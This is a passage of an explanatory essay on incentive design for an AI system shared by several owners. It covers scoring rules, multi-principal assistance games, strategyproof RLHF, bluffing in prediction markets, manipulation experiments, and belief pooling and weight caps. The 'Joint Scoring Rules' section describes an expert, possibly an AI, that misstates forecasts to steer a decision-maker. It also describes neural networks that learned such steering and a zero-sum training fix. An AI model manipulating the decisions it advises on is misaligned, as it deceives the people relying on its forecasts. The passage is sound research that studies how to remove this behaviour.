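Rewarding accuracy can fail to produce honest reports when people, rather than a fixed formula, decide whom to trust. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analyse an expert who wants to seem well informed and whom others judge by comparing the report with what happened. The expert typically does not want to report truthfully, and in equilibrium can credibly convey only part of what they know. Owners who renegotiate their weights according to who has seemed well informed could face this problem even if the system used a perfect scoring rule.

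All these experts want influence or reputation for its own sake. Bahel contrasts the experts that proper scoring rules are designed for, who have no stake in the event, with voters who care about the outcome. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) studies an expert who has a stake in the decision the forecast informs. For example, a division head may overstate demand for a product so that the company will fund its development. A scoring rule alone does not prevent this if the expert gains more from the decision than they lose on the score.

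Boutilier's remedy is to pay the expert for what they lose by being honest. In the simplest version, the payment is the difference between what the expert would have got from their preferred decision and what they got from the decision their forecast led to. If Bob reports 0.1, Alice would prefer to have all of a red cake and half of a green one. If she reports honestly, she loses the half of the green cake, so she is paid 20 if the cake is green and nothing if it is red. She then expects 29 whether or not she lies.

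In a partnership of two, Bob may have to fund this payment. Alice expects to receive 2 on average, since she expects a red cake, but Bob expects to pay 18. If he pays in units of his own utility, he expects to end up with 9, compared with 18 if she had lied. Boutilier shows that smaller payments also work if they cancel whatever the expert gains by changing the decision. But to guarantee honesty, the decision-maker must know the expert's utility function exactly. If the decision-maker knows it only partially, Boutilier can only limit how far the expert will stray from the truth and how much harm this does. Owners would then have to report their utilities, which they could also lie about.

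### Learning from what owners do

A system could learn about its owners from their behaviour instead of asking them. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it must infer from what the human does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses games with a single owner, who has no incentive to lie because the robot's objective is to satisfy that owner's preferences. With several owners, each has a reason to act as if they want something more strongly than they do.

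*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies people who each demonstrate a task to a robot, which then acts to maximise the sum of their inferred rewards. The paper applies Allan Gibbard's 1978 theorem that if nobody can gain by manipulating a procedure, it must be a random mixture of procedures that either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose from a fixed set of options. It also gives a fast algorithm for working out a good manipulation, so the calculation may not be too hard in practice. The dishonest person chooses a demonstration that, averaged with everyone else's, makes the robot behave as that person wants. In a small grid world with two people, the algorithm found the best false demonstration very quickly.

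Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn from work that matters to the people doing it, a procedure they call *collegial*. If Alice prefers pears but picks apples to mislead the robot, she is left with apples. β measures how much people care about the results of their own work compared with the robot's later actions. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, honesty is best whenever β exceeds M. Smaller values of β can also reduce the incentive to lie. In a vote among three people over three options, raising β from 0 to 1 cuts the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote dishonestly from a third to a ninth. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) explored the same idea in an earlier version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, using a simpler task in which people misled the robot by choosing options that were worse for themselves.

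Both versions are about preferences. The idea could extend to beliefs if owners had to act on the forecasts they reported, but only if those actions were sensitive enough to changes in the forecasts. Suppose the robot also buys decorations for Alice's own party, in whichever colour she says is more likely, and she gets 30 if they match the cake. If she reported 0.3, she would now lose 24 on the decorations. But she could report 0.52 and still get red decorations and the extra 2 from the cake.

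Companies train language models in a similar way through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens if these people want different things and answer strategically. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the model's behaviour, and that the aim is to maximise average reward. They show that people can manipulate two existing methods for combining diverse preferences. In one of these methods, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

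Strategyproofness can also reduce the reward here. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward, or half for two owners. They propose taking the median of the estimated preferences on each feature and estimating cautiously how well a policy will do. Someone already above the median cannot raise it by exaggerating further. Under extra assumptions about which policies are available, the gain from lying shrinks as each person supplies more data, and the result approaches the best policy as the number of people also grows. That convergence is of little use to a partnership of two. The method also doesn't account for different beliefs, since the people disagree only about which behaviour is better.

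### Honest reports of planted beliefs

Even a strategyproof rule protects Bob only against Alice's false reports about herself. Bob does best under such a rule by reporting what he believes, but Alice may have deceived him into believing it.

Suppose that under the exchange rule, Alice controls green by default and Bob controls red. Both are 90% sure of red, so Alice expects only 3. If she shows Bob a forged order that makes him think green is more likely, he honestly says so, they exchange, and she expects 27. The forgery gains her 24, compared with 7 under Critch and Russell's rule with equal weights. If the default were reversed, she would already expect 27, and Bob would instead gain by misleading her.

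The other strategyproof rules differ in who gains by deceiving the other owner. If one owner chooses from a menu, only the other gains by deceiving their co-owner. If the division of states is fixed, neither gains by giving the other a false belief about the colour, because beliefs don't affect who controls what, but the owners also can't bet on their disagreement. Under proper scoring rules, Alice still has a reason to deceive Bob, because her influence depends on her weight relative to his, and he loses weight by honestly reporting a false belief.

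Dishonest reports can even protect a deceived partner. When Alice and Bob both report 0.5 to a robot that halves the cake in a tie, neither can do better by changing their own report, whatever they believe about the colour. A forged order might change Bob's mind but not his report, so Alice would still get half the cake.

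## Misleading others when bets are settled again and again

Under the rules described so far, each owner reports once and the system runs on those reports. A system that works for years could instead let its owners revise their forecasts as it runs, and reward or penalise each revision. Prediction markets work this way. Traders buy and sell shares that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as a forecast of whether it will. Allowing revisions would give Alice a new way to profit from deceit, because she could mislead Bob with one forecast and exploit his mistake with the next.

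### A price that anyone can move

An ordinary betting market needs two people who want opposite sides of a bet, and a partnership may not have them. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) describes the *market scoring rule*, which needs only one person. The market always has a current forecast, which anyone may replace. Whoever replaces it pays what the old forecast earns under a proper scoring rule and collects what the new one earns.

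Under the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability of a red cake from r to s receives

ln(s/r) if the cake is red, and ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)) if it is green.

Suppose the price of red is 0.5 and Alice believes the probability is 0.9. If she moves the price to 0.9, she gains 0.588 if the cake is red and loses 1.609 if it is green. On average she expects

0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 ≈ 0.368.

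The logarithmic score is proper, so no other single move would earn her more on average.

In practice, traders buy shares until the price reaches the forecast they want. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which uses this rule for markets in which the traders are AI agents, gives the price of a "Yes" share as

e^(ηY) / (e^(ηY) + e^(ηN)),

where Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No shares outstanding and η sets how sharply the price responds to trades. If η is 1 and nobody has traded yet, Alice buys about 2.2 shares in red for 1.61 in total, and each share pays her 1 if the cake is red.

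A sponsor funds the market. Each trader pays what is owed on the previous forecast, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts. For a cake that may be red or green, with a starting price of 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most 0.693. The subsidy gives cautious traders a reason to take part. Without it, Milgrom and Stokey's argument against trading would apply.

### Alice's bluff

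Alice may do better by trading twice. Suppose she first lowers the price to 0.1, as if she had learned that the cake was green. Bob, who has no evidence of his own, takes the drop as a sign that green is even more likely than the price implies and lowers the price further, to 0.05. Alice then raises it to 0.9.

| Trade | If red | If green | Average, by Alice's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice moves the price from 0.5 to 0.1 | −1.609 | 0.588 | −1.390 |
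| Bob moves it from 0.1 to 0.05 | −0.693 | 0.054 | −0.618 |
| Alice moves it from 0.05 to 0.9 | 2.890 | −2.251 | 2.376 |

Alice expects 0.986 from her two trades, 0.618 more than she would get by trading honestly. The extra 0.618 is Bob's expected loss, and the sponsor's expected cost is the same whether or not Alice trades honestly.

Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, define *bluffing* as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders and profit from their mistakes. If Bob leaves the price at 0.1, Alice's bluff earns nothing extra, because her two trades add up to the 0.368 she would expect from betting honestly. If he sees through it and moves the price back to 0.5, her probabilities give him an expected gain of 1.390 and her an overall expected loss of 1.022. If he will either follow her or move the price back, she needs to be at least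 69% sure that he will follow for the bluff to be worthwhile. She also has to trade again after him, because if the market closes before she can, she is left with the loss from her first trade.

A bluff therefore costs money before it earns any, unlike a lie told in conversation. The cost may make the bluff more convincing, since Bob can see that Alice has bet her own money on green.

### When traders expect bluffs

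Bob is naive in this example, but Chen and colleagues study sophisticated traders who start from the same prior, know what kinds of clues the others may have, and work out when a bluff would be profitable. Whether honesty is an equilibrium depends on how the traders' clues are related.

Suppose Alice and Bob each glimpse the same cake, which is equally likely to be red or green, and each glimpse shows the right colour 80% of the time. Alice sees red. If she honestly moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8, she expects to earn 0.19. If she pretends to have seen green and Bob believes her, she expects to lose 0.08, even if she corrects the price after he trades. If she waits until he has traded, she expects to earn only 0.13, because the two glimpses give partly the same information and hers is worth more before he reveals his.

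These glimpses are *conditionally independent*, meaning that if you know the true colour, learning Alice's glimpse doesn't help you predict Bob's. Chen and colleagues proved that when clues are informative and conditionally independent, and the number of trades is finite, the only equilibrium under the logarithmic rule is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. Owners whose sensors measure the same thing would be in roughly this position.

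The result is different if each owner knows a separate part of the answer. Suppose a product launch succeeds only if both Alice's component and Bob's component work. Chen and colleagues model this kind of case as a market on whether two coins both show heads, where each trader sees a different coin. With fair coins, the price starts at 0.25.

If Alice's coin shows tails, she knows the answer is no. She can move the price to zero and earn 0.288, or she can bluff by moving it to 0.5, as she would with heads, and lose 0.405 on that move. If Bob also has tails, he moves the price to zero and leaves her with the loss. If he has heads, he raises the price, and she profits by bringing it down to zero. If Bob trusted her completely, he would raise it to 1, and under the logarithmic rule his loss would have no limit. Complete honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium, because Bob's trust would make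 bluffing too profitable.

Chen and colleagues found an equilibrium for the case where Alice has only these two opening moves. In it, she bluffs one time in three when she has tails. Bob knows this, so when he has heads he raises the price only to 0.75. Each bluff then costs her 0.405, and half the time it earns her 1.386. Her average net gain is 0.288, exactly what she would earn by being honest.

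In this equilibrium, Bob knows exactly how often Alice bluffs and makes no error, but the possibility of a bluff still lowers his average profit. He earns 0.275, about a fifth less than the 0.347 he would earn if Alice were always honest. Her average profit rises from 0.216 to 0.288, a gain of a third.

Dimitrov and Sami showed in 2008 that such cases are not unusual. In their model of two partly informed traders, honest trading is generally not an equilibrium under the logarithmic rule. The University of Michigan's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* describes their remedy of charging participants for later trades. Chen and colleagues analyse a version that pays out less on each later trade. In the cake example, Alice's bluff stops being worthwhile if the rule counts her last trade at less than 74% of its full value. But the discount would also apply to an honest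 owner who learns something late, and owners of a system that runs for decades will learn most of what they know after it starts.

### Whether the truth comes out

The final price may be accurate even if traders bluff. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that for a broad class of bets, the price approaches what the traders would believe if they pooled all their information as trading nears its end. This holds in every equilibrium, even if the traders' clues are not independent. He calls these bets, which include the bet on two heads, *separable*. Roughly, a bet is separable if, as long as the answer is uncertain, at least one trader might have a clue that would change the forecast.

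If Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins, neither can tell from their own coin whether the two match. The price of a bet on a match can therefore stay at 0.5, even though together they know the answer. Two companies could have the same problem with a bet on whether their components are compatible, if each knows only which version it has built.

Ostrovsky's result also depends on the traders' beliefs, preferences and information. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found that a market in separable bets can fail to pool information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike bets with unclear odds. The starting price, which an uninformed market maker sets, can then affect how much information the market reveals. They found this in theory and in an experiment, and they define a narrower class of bets that avoids it. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes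 in traders' private information can make a bet stop being separable. To deal with this, they study a market in which traders can acquire more information.

An accurate final price is also less useful to owners whose system acts before the price becomes accurate. If the robot buys decorations while Alice's bluff has the price at 0.05, it buys green ones, and they stay green after she corrects the price.

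### Markets with paid manipulators

Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on how much damage manipulators do. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter published an experiment in which some traders received a bonus that depended on the median price, which gave them a reason to distort it. Prices were no less accurate, because the other traders allowed for the manipulation when deciding which offers to accept.

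Manipulation can even make the average price more accurate in the market that Hanson and Oprea (2009) model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, where the other traders do not know what price the manipulator wants. Someone who trades for reasons other than profit makes informed trading more profitable, so other traders have more reason to become informed. But this requires other people who can find out the truth and trade on it, and in a partnership of two, the only other trader is the one Alice wants to mislead.

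Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied a situation closer to that of owners who act on a forecast. They ran 14 sessions of 14 rounds each, for a total of 196 markets. Each session had eight traders and four managers. In every round, one of three possible states was true. Half of the traders learned that one of the other two states was false, and the rest learned that the second was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true state. The traders traded for two minutes. The managers then saw the prices of all trades and voted on a policy. The right policy earned each manager 400 points, a wrong one lost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned them 100.

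In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They knew that a particular state was false, and they would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose the policy suited to that state. In half the sessions, everybody knew whether manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and the other traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

Without manipulators, the true state had the highest price in over 90% of markets. This fell to 75% when everyone knew manipulators were present and 68% when people could only suspect it. The manipulators rarely pushed the price of the false state above that of the true one and mostly made the prices less clear. They still profited, averaging 605 points when their presence was common knowledge and 667 when it wasn't, compared with the 250 they would have received if they had done nothing and the managers had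 chosen correctly.

Suspicion also did harm in markets without manipulators. Prices in those markets were as informative as ever, and a manager who always followed them would have earned 374 points on average, but the managers' actual votes were worth 237. When manipulators were present, the votes were worth less than the 100 points managers could have earned by ignoring the market, although following the highest price would still have earned more than 100. Some managers had begun to vote against the prices, as if manipulation made the opposite outcome more likely.

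Choo and colleagues also discuss earlier experiments. In one by Deck, Lin and Porter, manipulators made prices completely uninformative, and inexperienced forecasters who relied on the prices did worse than chance. Maciejovsky and Budescu compared markets with group discussion when some participants had a reason to mislead. The markets performed better, but people trusted the discussions more. Owners who distrust a market between them might therefore go back to discussion and be easier to deceive. Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer because manipulators usually hide what they do, but one political party openly asked its supporters to push up its price in an election market.

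### Trading for influence

A shared system would reward its owners with priority weight instead of money. One way to apply Hanson's rule is to wait until the system observes the outcome and then, for each trade, multiply the owner's weight by that outcome's price after the trade divided by its price before. If Alice moves the price of red from 0.5 to 0.9 and the cake is red, her weight is multiplied by 1.8. The next table applies this to the earlier trades, with equal starting weights and the same rule for dividing the cake.

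| What the owners do | Alice's weight if red | Alice's weight if green | Alice expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trades | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Alice trades honestly, Bob does nothing | 64% | 17% | 18 |
| Alice bluffs and Bob follows | 88% | 15% | 27 |
| Alice bluffs and Bob moves the price back to 0.5 | 7% | 39% | 2 |

Honest trading now earns Alice less than doing nothing. It raises her weight to 64% if the cake is red, just short of the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake, and she loses everything if the cake is green. Chen and colleagues assume that traders value every unit of profit equally. But a small gain in influence may change nothing, even when a small loss could change who gets the cake. A rule that encourages honest forecasts when the reward is money may therefore lead owners to keep quiet when the reward is influence.

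A successful bluff gains Alice 9 more than honest trading, the same amount she gained by lying instead of staying silent before the agreement. If she thinks Bob will either follow her or move the price back, she needs to be at least 72% sure he will follow before she prefers bluffing to doing nothing. That is close to the 69% she needed when trading for money.

The owners' market also has no sponsor to subsidise it. Whatever share of influence Alice gains, Bob loses, so they cannot both profit as traders in a subsidised market can. Losses may also last longer. A trader who loses money can stop trading or bring in more, but an owner who loses influence has less say in everything the system does from then on, possibly including which questions it investigates next.

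Whether Alice can bluff Bob also depends on why he thinks she disagrees with him. In Chen and colleagues' model, traders share a prior, so they always take a price change as a sign of information. If Bob thinks Alice's opinions come from her general outlook, he will not follow her when she moves the price, and she gains nothing by bluffing. This makes him harder to bluff with several bets, even though the same view made him easier to exploit with a single bet before the agreement.

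Critch and Russell's own rule prevents bluffs of this kind because it fixes the owners' priors when they sign. Owners who want a system that accounts for what they learn later would have to accept some risk of such bluffs.

### Making a forecast come true

An owner can also profit by changing what happens or what the system sees, without misleading anyone about the future. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on the even bet, and she secretly shines a red lamp on the cake. By her own probabilities, this raises her expected payoff only from 27 to 30, because she was already 90% sure of red. If she had privately thought the colours were equally likely, the lamp would have gained her 15. Tampering is therefore most tempting to an owner who doubts the forecast the policy uses on their behalf, including one who misreported it.

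Misleading a co-owner can gain much more influence if the system scores many small forecasts. Suppose it observes every evening whether a lamp in Alice's office is on, which doesn't matter to either Alice or Bob. Each morning Alice tosses a coin to decide whether the lamp will be on, and reports the result as her forecast. Bob can't see the coin, so he can do no better than 50%. The ratio of her weight to his doubles every evening. If they start with equal weights, she outweighs him by 1,024 to one after ten evenings.

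Bob was advised to keep 5% on Alice's model, but this does not protect him here because he cannot assign 5% to a pattern he does not know. Even if he is certain that she controls the lamp, he can only guess whether it will be on.

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies the general problem that prediction markets can give people a reason to take harmful actions that affect the outcome. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen could reward someone for carrying one out, and a company's market on whether a product will ship on time could reward an employee for delaying it.

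Suppose a company scores its employees' forecasts of a launch by subtracting the square of the error from 1. An employee who gives the launch a 20% chance gets 0.96 if it fails and 0.36 if it succeeds, so they gain 0.6 by sabotaging a launch that would have succeeded. A bonus of 1 for a successful launch would remove this incentive without affecting honesty, because the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast. But everyone who could sabotage the launch needs their own bonus. Shi and colleagues proved that this kind of expense is unavoidable in the worst case. With n participants, a mechanism that never rewards harmful actions can cost the organiser about n times as much as one that sometimes does.

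The remedy also depends on everyone knowing which outcome is undesirable. A company can pay for successful launches because it wants them. But Alice and Bob disagree about who should get the cake, so a bonus that discourages Alice from tampering could give Bob a reason to tamper.

People who can affect an outcome may also cooperate to profit from it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses two people who can trade on the result of a vote they both take part in. If the second person is unlikely to trade, the first sets a price that reflects the expected result. Otherwise, the first sets a price that lets them both profit. In one example with a quadratic scoring rule, this happens once the second person's chance of trading reaches about 5%. Two owners who trade only for influence over their own system have no sponsor to exploit,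 although three owners could work together against a fourth.

### Advisers who prefer predictable actions

An adviser can influence events by influencing a decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a project to succeed and can choose between an action with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. An expert, who may be an AI system, forecasts both and earns a logarithmic score for the action chosen. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker picks the better action and the expert's average score is −0.69. If the expert falsely says that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one, and the expert's average score rises to −0.56 because the worse action's outcome is easier to predict.

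*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes consulting at least two experts and paying each one their own score minus the average score of the others. An expert then gains nothing by steering the decision toward a predictable action, because doing so raises everyone's score equally. If a second expert honestly says 50%, and the decision-maker uses the more favourable forecast for each action, the lie no longer changes the decision, and the liar expects to score 0.22 less than the honest expert. The paper proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and experts alike, only zero-sum scoring of this kind can lead the decision-maker to the best action while keeping the experts honest about that action.

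The paper also tests the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained on their own accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker's choice. They became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took and less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept improving. This training also largely removed the manipulation from networks that had already learned it.

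The priority weights in a shared system already work this way. With two owners, the change in the log-odds of Alice's weight is her logarithmic score minus Bob's. If they hold the same beliefs and care only about their weights, neither gains by steering the system toward predictable events.

But the theorems in *Joint Scoring Rules* assume that all the experts know the same true probabilities, which isn't the case when owners disagree. Suppose the system can either inspect the cake, which Alice thinks is 90% likely to be red and Bob thinks is equally likely to be either colour, or toss a coin that both consider fair. Alice expects her log-odds to rise by 0.368 if it inspects the cake and not to change if it tosses the coin. She therefore has a reason to steer the system toward questions she thinks Bob has wrong, including tests of any false belief she has planted in him.

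## Decision rules that pay less for being right

Alice can profit from Bob's mistakes because the system moves influence, or cake, toward the owner who predicts better. Owners who worry about deceit could choose a rule that moves less. Such a rule would also shrink the honest bet, which raises what Alice and Bob each expect from 20 to 27, so the owners have to weigh that gain against the risk of deceit.

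### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2016, written in 1997) argues that such bets deserve no special respect. Mongin imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour, which an international organisation would pay for. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to end the traditional way of life. The other group treasures that way of life and wants the bridge because it expects only a little added convenience. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, meaning agreement on a choice for contradictory reasons, and argues that it gives the organisation no reason to build.

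The even bet on the cake has the same structure. Alice and Bob each want the cake, and both favour the bet because Alice expects red and Bob expects green. In the standard theory of rational choice that Mongin uses, two people can find infinitely many such bets whenever their probabilities differ and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. A system that looks for every mutual gain between disagreeing owners would therefore never run out of such bets.

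Owners could run into the same problem when they choose how to govern the system. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds voting rule, because each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it.

Mongin has in mind an outside observer who judges on behalf of society, whereas owners sign for themselves. He also argues only that unanimity doesn't settle the matter, not that the bridge is a mistake. But Critch doesn't defend the bets either. He told Filan that his result is "not normative" and that he doesn't think people should do things that way. He fears that someone will run the formula, people will sign up because it looks great by their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs are wrong will lose badly. He would add fairness as a constraint, and the NIPS referee's view that people often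 prefer a fair deal to a Pareto optimal one is some reason to expect owners to accept that.

### A test for bets

Banning every deal between people who disagree would go too far. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two deals. In one, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third. In the other, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She is 90% sure it will succeed but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he will supply the million for half the profit because he still expects to gain $0.8 million on average.

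Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill do, but their deal doesn't depend on the disagreement. Both would still want to sign if Barry came to share Agnes's view, whereas no shared view would make both Ann and Bill want to bet. The *no-betting condition* therefore requires that everyone affected prefer the new plan to the old one given their own beliefs, and that they would all prefer it under at least one shared set of probabilities.

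The cake bet fails the second part because no single probability of red makes both owners prefer it to halving. Under any shared probability, the bet is worth 30 in total, compared with 40 for halving. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a pure bet never passes if everyone starts from a position that doesn't depend on the outcome and nobody likes risk for its own sake.

The second part of the test uses the owners' utilities but not their beliefs, which makes it useful against deceit. Alice's forged order changes what Bob believes about the cake, but it cannot create a shared probability that would justify the bet, so nobody has to find out whether the disagreement is sincere. Gilboa and colleagues mention this advantage, noting that definitions that rely on people's beliefs may be open to manipulation.

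The result depends on what the owners compare the bet with. If the alternative is no deal, which would give each only 10, the bet passes the test, because each expects 15 at even odds. Once they have signed the bet, they cannot replace it with halving under the same test, because both would have to prefer halving given their own beliefs. Owners are therefore better protected if they first agree to halve the cake and then apply the test to every proposed change.

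A deceiver could also get almost any bet approved by adding to the list of possible events an unlikely one in which everyone does very well. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and can put them into a joint project. Abigail is certain of an event in which she gets 3 and Bart gets nothing, and Bart is certain of one in which he gets 3 and she gets nothing. In a third event both get 4, but neither thinks it can happen. The project passes the test because each would expect 2.33 if the three events were equally likely. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong avoid this problem by considering only probabilities that lie between those the parties hold, but that requires asking the parties what they believe, and they can lie.

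Gilboa and colleagues suggest that regulators might require the parties to a large financial deal to produce one set of probabilities under which they all gain. They think the case for this requirement is strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. Governments and company boards are in a similar position when they bet their citizens' or shareholders' influence over a shared system. But Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the condition might exclude too many deals when people cannot put a single probability on what they face, which would describe many people thinking about advanced AI.

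### Fixed weights

A simpler way to remove the bet is to keep the priority weights fixed. The system still judges what is good for each owner by that owner's updated beliefs, but an owner no longer gains weight by predicting accurately. With equal weights, the system always splits the cake in half, so Alice gains nothing by forging a bakery order. But each owner gives up the 7 they expected to gain from the bet.

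An owner can still benefit from misleading another if the false belief changes the system's estimate of an owner's needs. In the greenhouse example, the robot heats Bob's plants because he expects to lose 15 without heat and Alice expects to lose 10. If Alice convinces him that his plants are a hardy variety with only a 10% risk, his expected loss drops to 5 and the robot heats hers. She avoids an expected loss of 10, and if his first estimate was right, he takes on an expected loss of 15. Neither owner's weight has changed, and the robot may never see anything that exposes the lie.

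The system can also end up making the bet if it can make commitments. Suppose that before the cake arrives, the robot can tell the baker to deliver it to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Given their own beliefs at that moment, each owner values this instruction at 27, and values waiting and halving the cake at 20. A robot with fixed weights would therefore send the instruction, and Alice would gain as much from her forgery as before. To prevent the bet, the owners would have to forbid such commitments or make the robot evaluate them using a shared probability.

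### One forecast for both owners

The system could pool the owners' beliefs into a shared probability and use it for everything. A *linear pool* takes a weighted average of their probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its owner's share, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With equal shares, both methods give a 0.5 chance of a red cake. The robot then halves the cake and has no reason to instruct the baker.

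The two pools differ in how much influence they give an owner who turns out to be right. In the shipment example, 60% of shipments arrive on time, and Alice predicts 0.6 while Bob predicts 0.5. If the system averages their two models at the start and then updates by Bayes' rule, its forecast begins at 0.55 and typically reaches about 0.59 after 100 shipments, because Alice's model gains weight within the pool. Being right still gives her more influence over what the system believes, but not over whose interests it serves. A logarithmic pool of the same two models stays at 0.55 however many shipments the system observes, so Alice gains no influence by being right.

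Owners might still choose the logarithmic pool for its consistency. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, under mild conditions, a group can both maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule only if it combines values by a weighted sum and beliefs by a logarithmic pool. A group that instead averages its members' current beliefs at each step can maximise expected utility, but its beliefs won't follow Bayes' rule.

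Both pools also discard the reasons behind a forecast. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, then estimate the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Suppose that 10% of the balls are white and both people draw white. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other also drew white, so each answers 10%. Both pools then give 10% too, although the correct answer is 100%. An observer who knew the set-up would work this out from the two answers. Pooling is therefore a poor substitute for getting owners to share what they know, and it does nothing about an owner who withholds it.

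Pooling also gives owners a new reason to lie. Under fixed weights, the robot ignores Alice's opinion of Bob's greenhouse, but under pooling it might average both owners' estimates for each greenhouse. Suppose both privately believe that her plants have a 20% chance of dying and his have a 30% chance. If she claims that his have only a 5% chance, the average for his plants falls to 17.5%, below the 20% for hers, and the robot heats her greenhouse. An extreme claim shifts a logarithmic pool even more. If she says 0.1%, the linear pool puts the risk to Bob's plants at about 15%, but the logarithmic pool puts it at 2%.

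Owners who want the same thing have this problem too. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies a group that invests its common wealth according to a linear pool of its members' beliefs. They all want the wealth to grow, have the same attitude to risk, and know one another's beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of an event and Bob is 60% sure, and the system bets a share of their money on the event equal to the average of the probabilities they report. If both are honest, that share is 75%. Alice would like it to be 90%, so she claims to be certain, which raises it to 80%. Bob wants 60%, so he claims to be only 20% sure, which lowers it to 60%. Alice cannot exaggerate any further, so her greater confidence has no effect.

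In general, with two owners and two possible outcomes, this contest ends at the median of one half and their two true beliefs. If the system used that median as its rule, neither owner would gain by exaggerating. This solution does not generalize far. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (Feys, 2026) shows that with three or more outcomes, every logarithmic pool that treats everyone alike is open to manipulation if each person wants the pool to be as close as possible to their own belief.

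A pool also doesn't stop Alice from trying to change Bob's beliefs directly. In the investment example, she wants him to agree with her, so she has no reason to give him a belief she thinks is false, though she may exaggerate her evidence. In the greenhouse example, she still benefits if Bob has a false belief about how hardy his plants are.

### A limit on how far weights can move

Owners who want to reward accuracy a little could let the weights move but cap the ratio between them. The system would use Critch and Russell's formula, with the same priors, until the ratio reached the cap. This protects an owner who has made a serious mistake. In the FrozenLake experiment, a cap of 2 to 1 would have left Owner 1 with a third of the total weight after the first slip, instead of nothing. Alice's trick of forecasting the lamp in her own office would bring the ratio to the same cap after one evening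 and gain her nothing more.

For the cake, a cap on the ratio of the owners' weights either removes the bet or leaves it unchanged. Neither owner can get a whole cake with less than two thirds of the weight, so a cap that keeps the ratio below 2 to 1 removes both the 7 points that Alice can gain by lying and the 7 points that each owner expects from an honest disagreement. A cap of 2.1 to 1 brings the whole bet back, because Alice can get all of a red cake with slightly more than twice Bob's weight.

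The effect is gradual when the system can divide money in any ratio. The next table assumes that both owners start with equal weights and have logarithmic utility, that Alice is 90% sure of red, and that Bob has been deceived into thinking red is only 10% likely. Each figure is the guaranteed share of the money that would be worth as much to the owner as their actual position, calculated with Alice's probabilities for both owners.

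| Highest ratio allowed | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 72% | 12% |
| 4 to 1 | 70% | 23% |
| 2 to 1 | 62% | 36% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 58% | 42% |
| Weights never move | 50% | 50% |

A cap of 4 to 1 takes very little from Alice, the liar, but almost doubles what Bob, her victim, keeps. With a cap of 2 to 1, Alice loses just under half of her gain from lying, and Bob avoids more than 60% of his loss. Caps therefore limit the damage from lying more than they discourage it.

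They also create an incentive for a different lie. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, Bob sincerely reports a 10% chance of red, and the cap is 2 to 1. Alice reaches the cap on a red cake by reporting any probability of at least 20%, so she does best by reporting exactly 20%. She still gets two thirds of the money if the cake is red, but her share if it is green is 47% instead of the 33% she would get by reporting honestly. Her position improves from 62% to 64%, and Bob's, by his own beliefs, falls from 62% to 51%.

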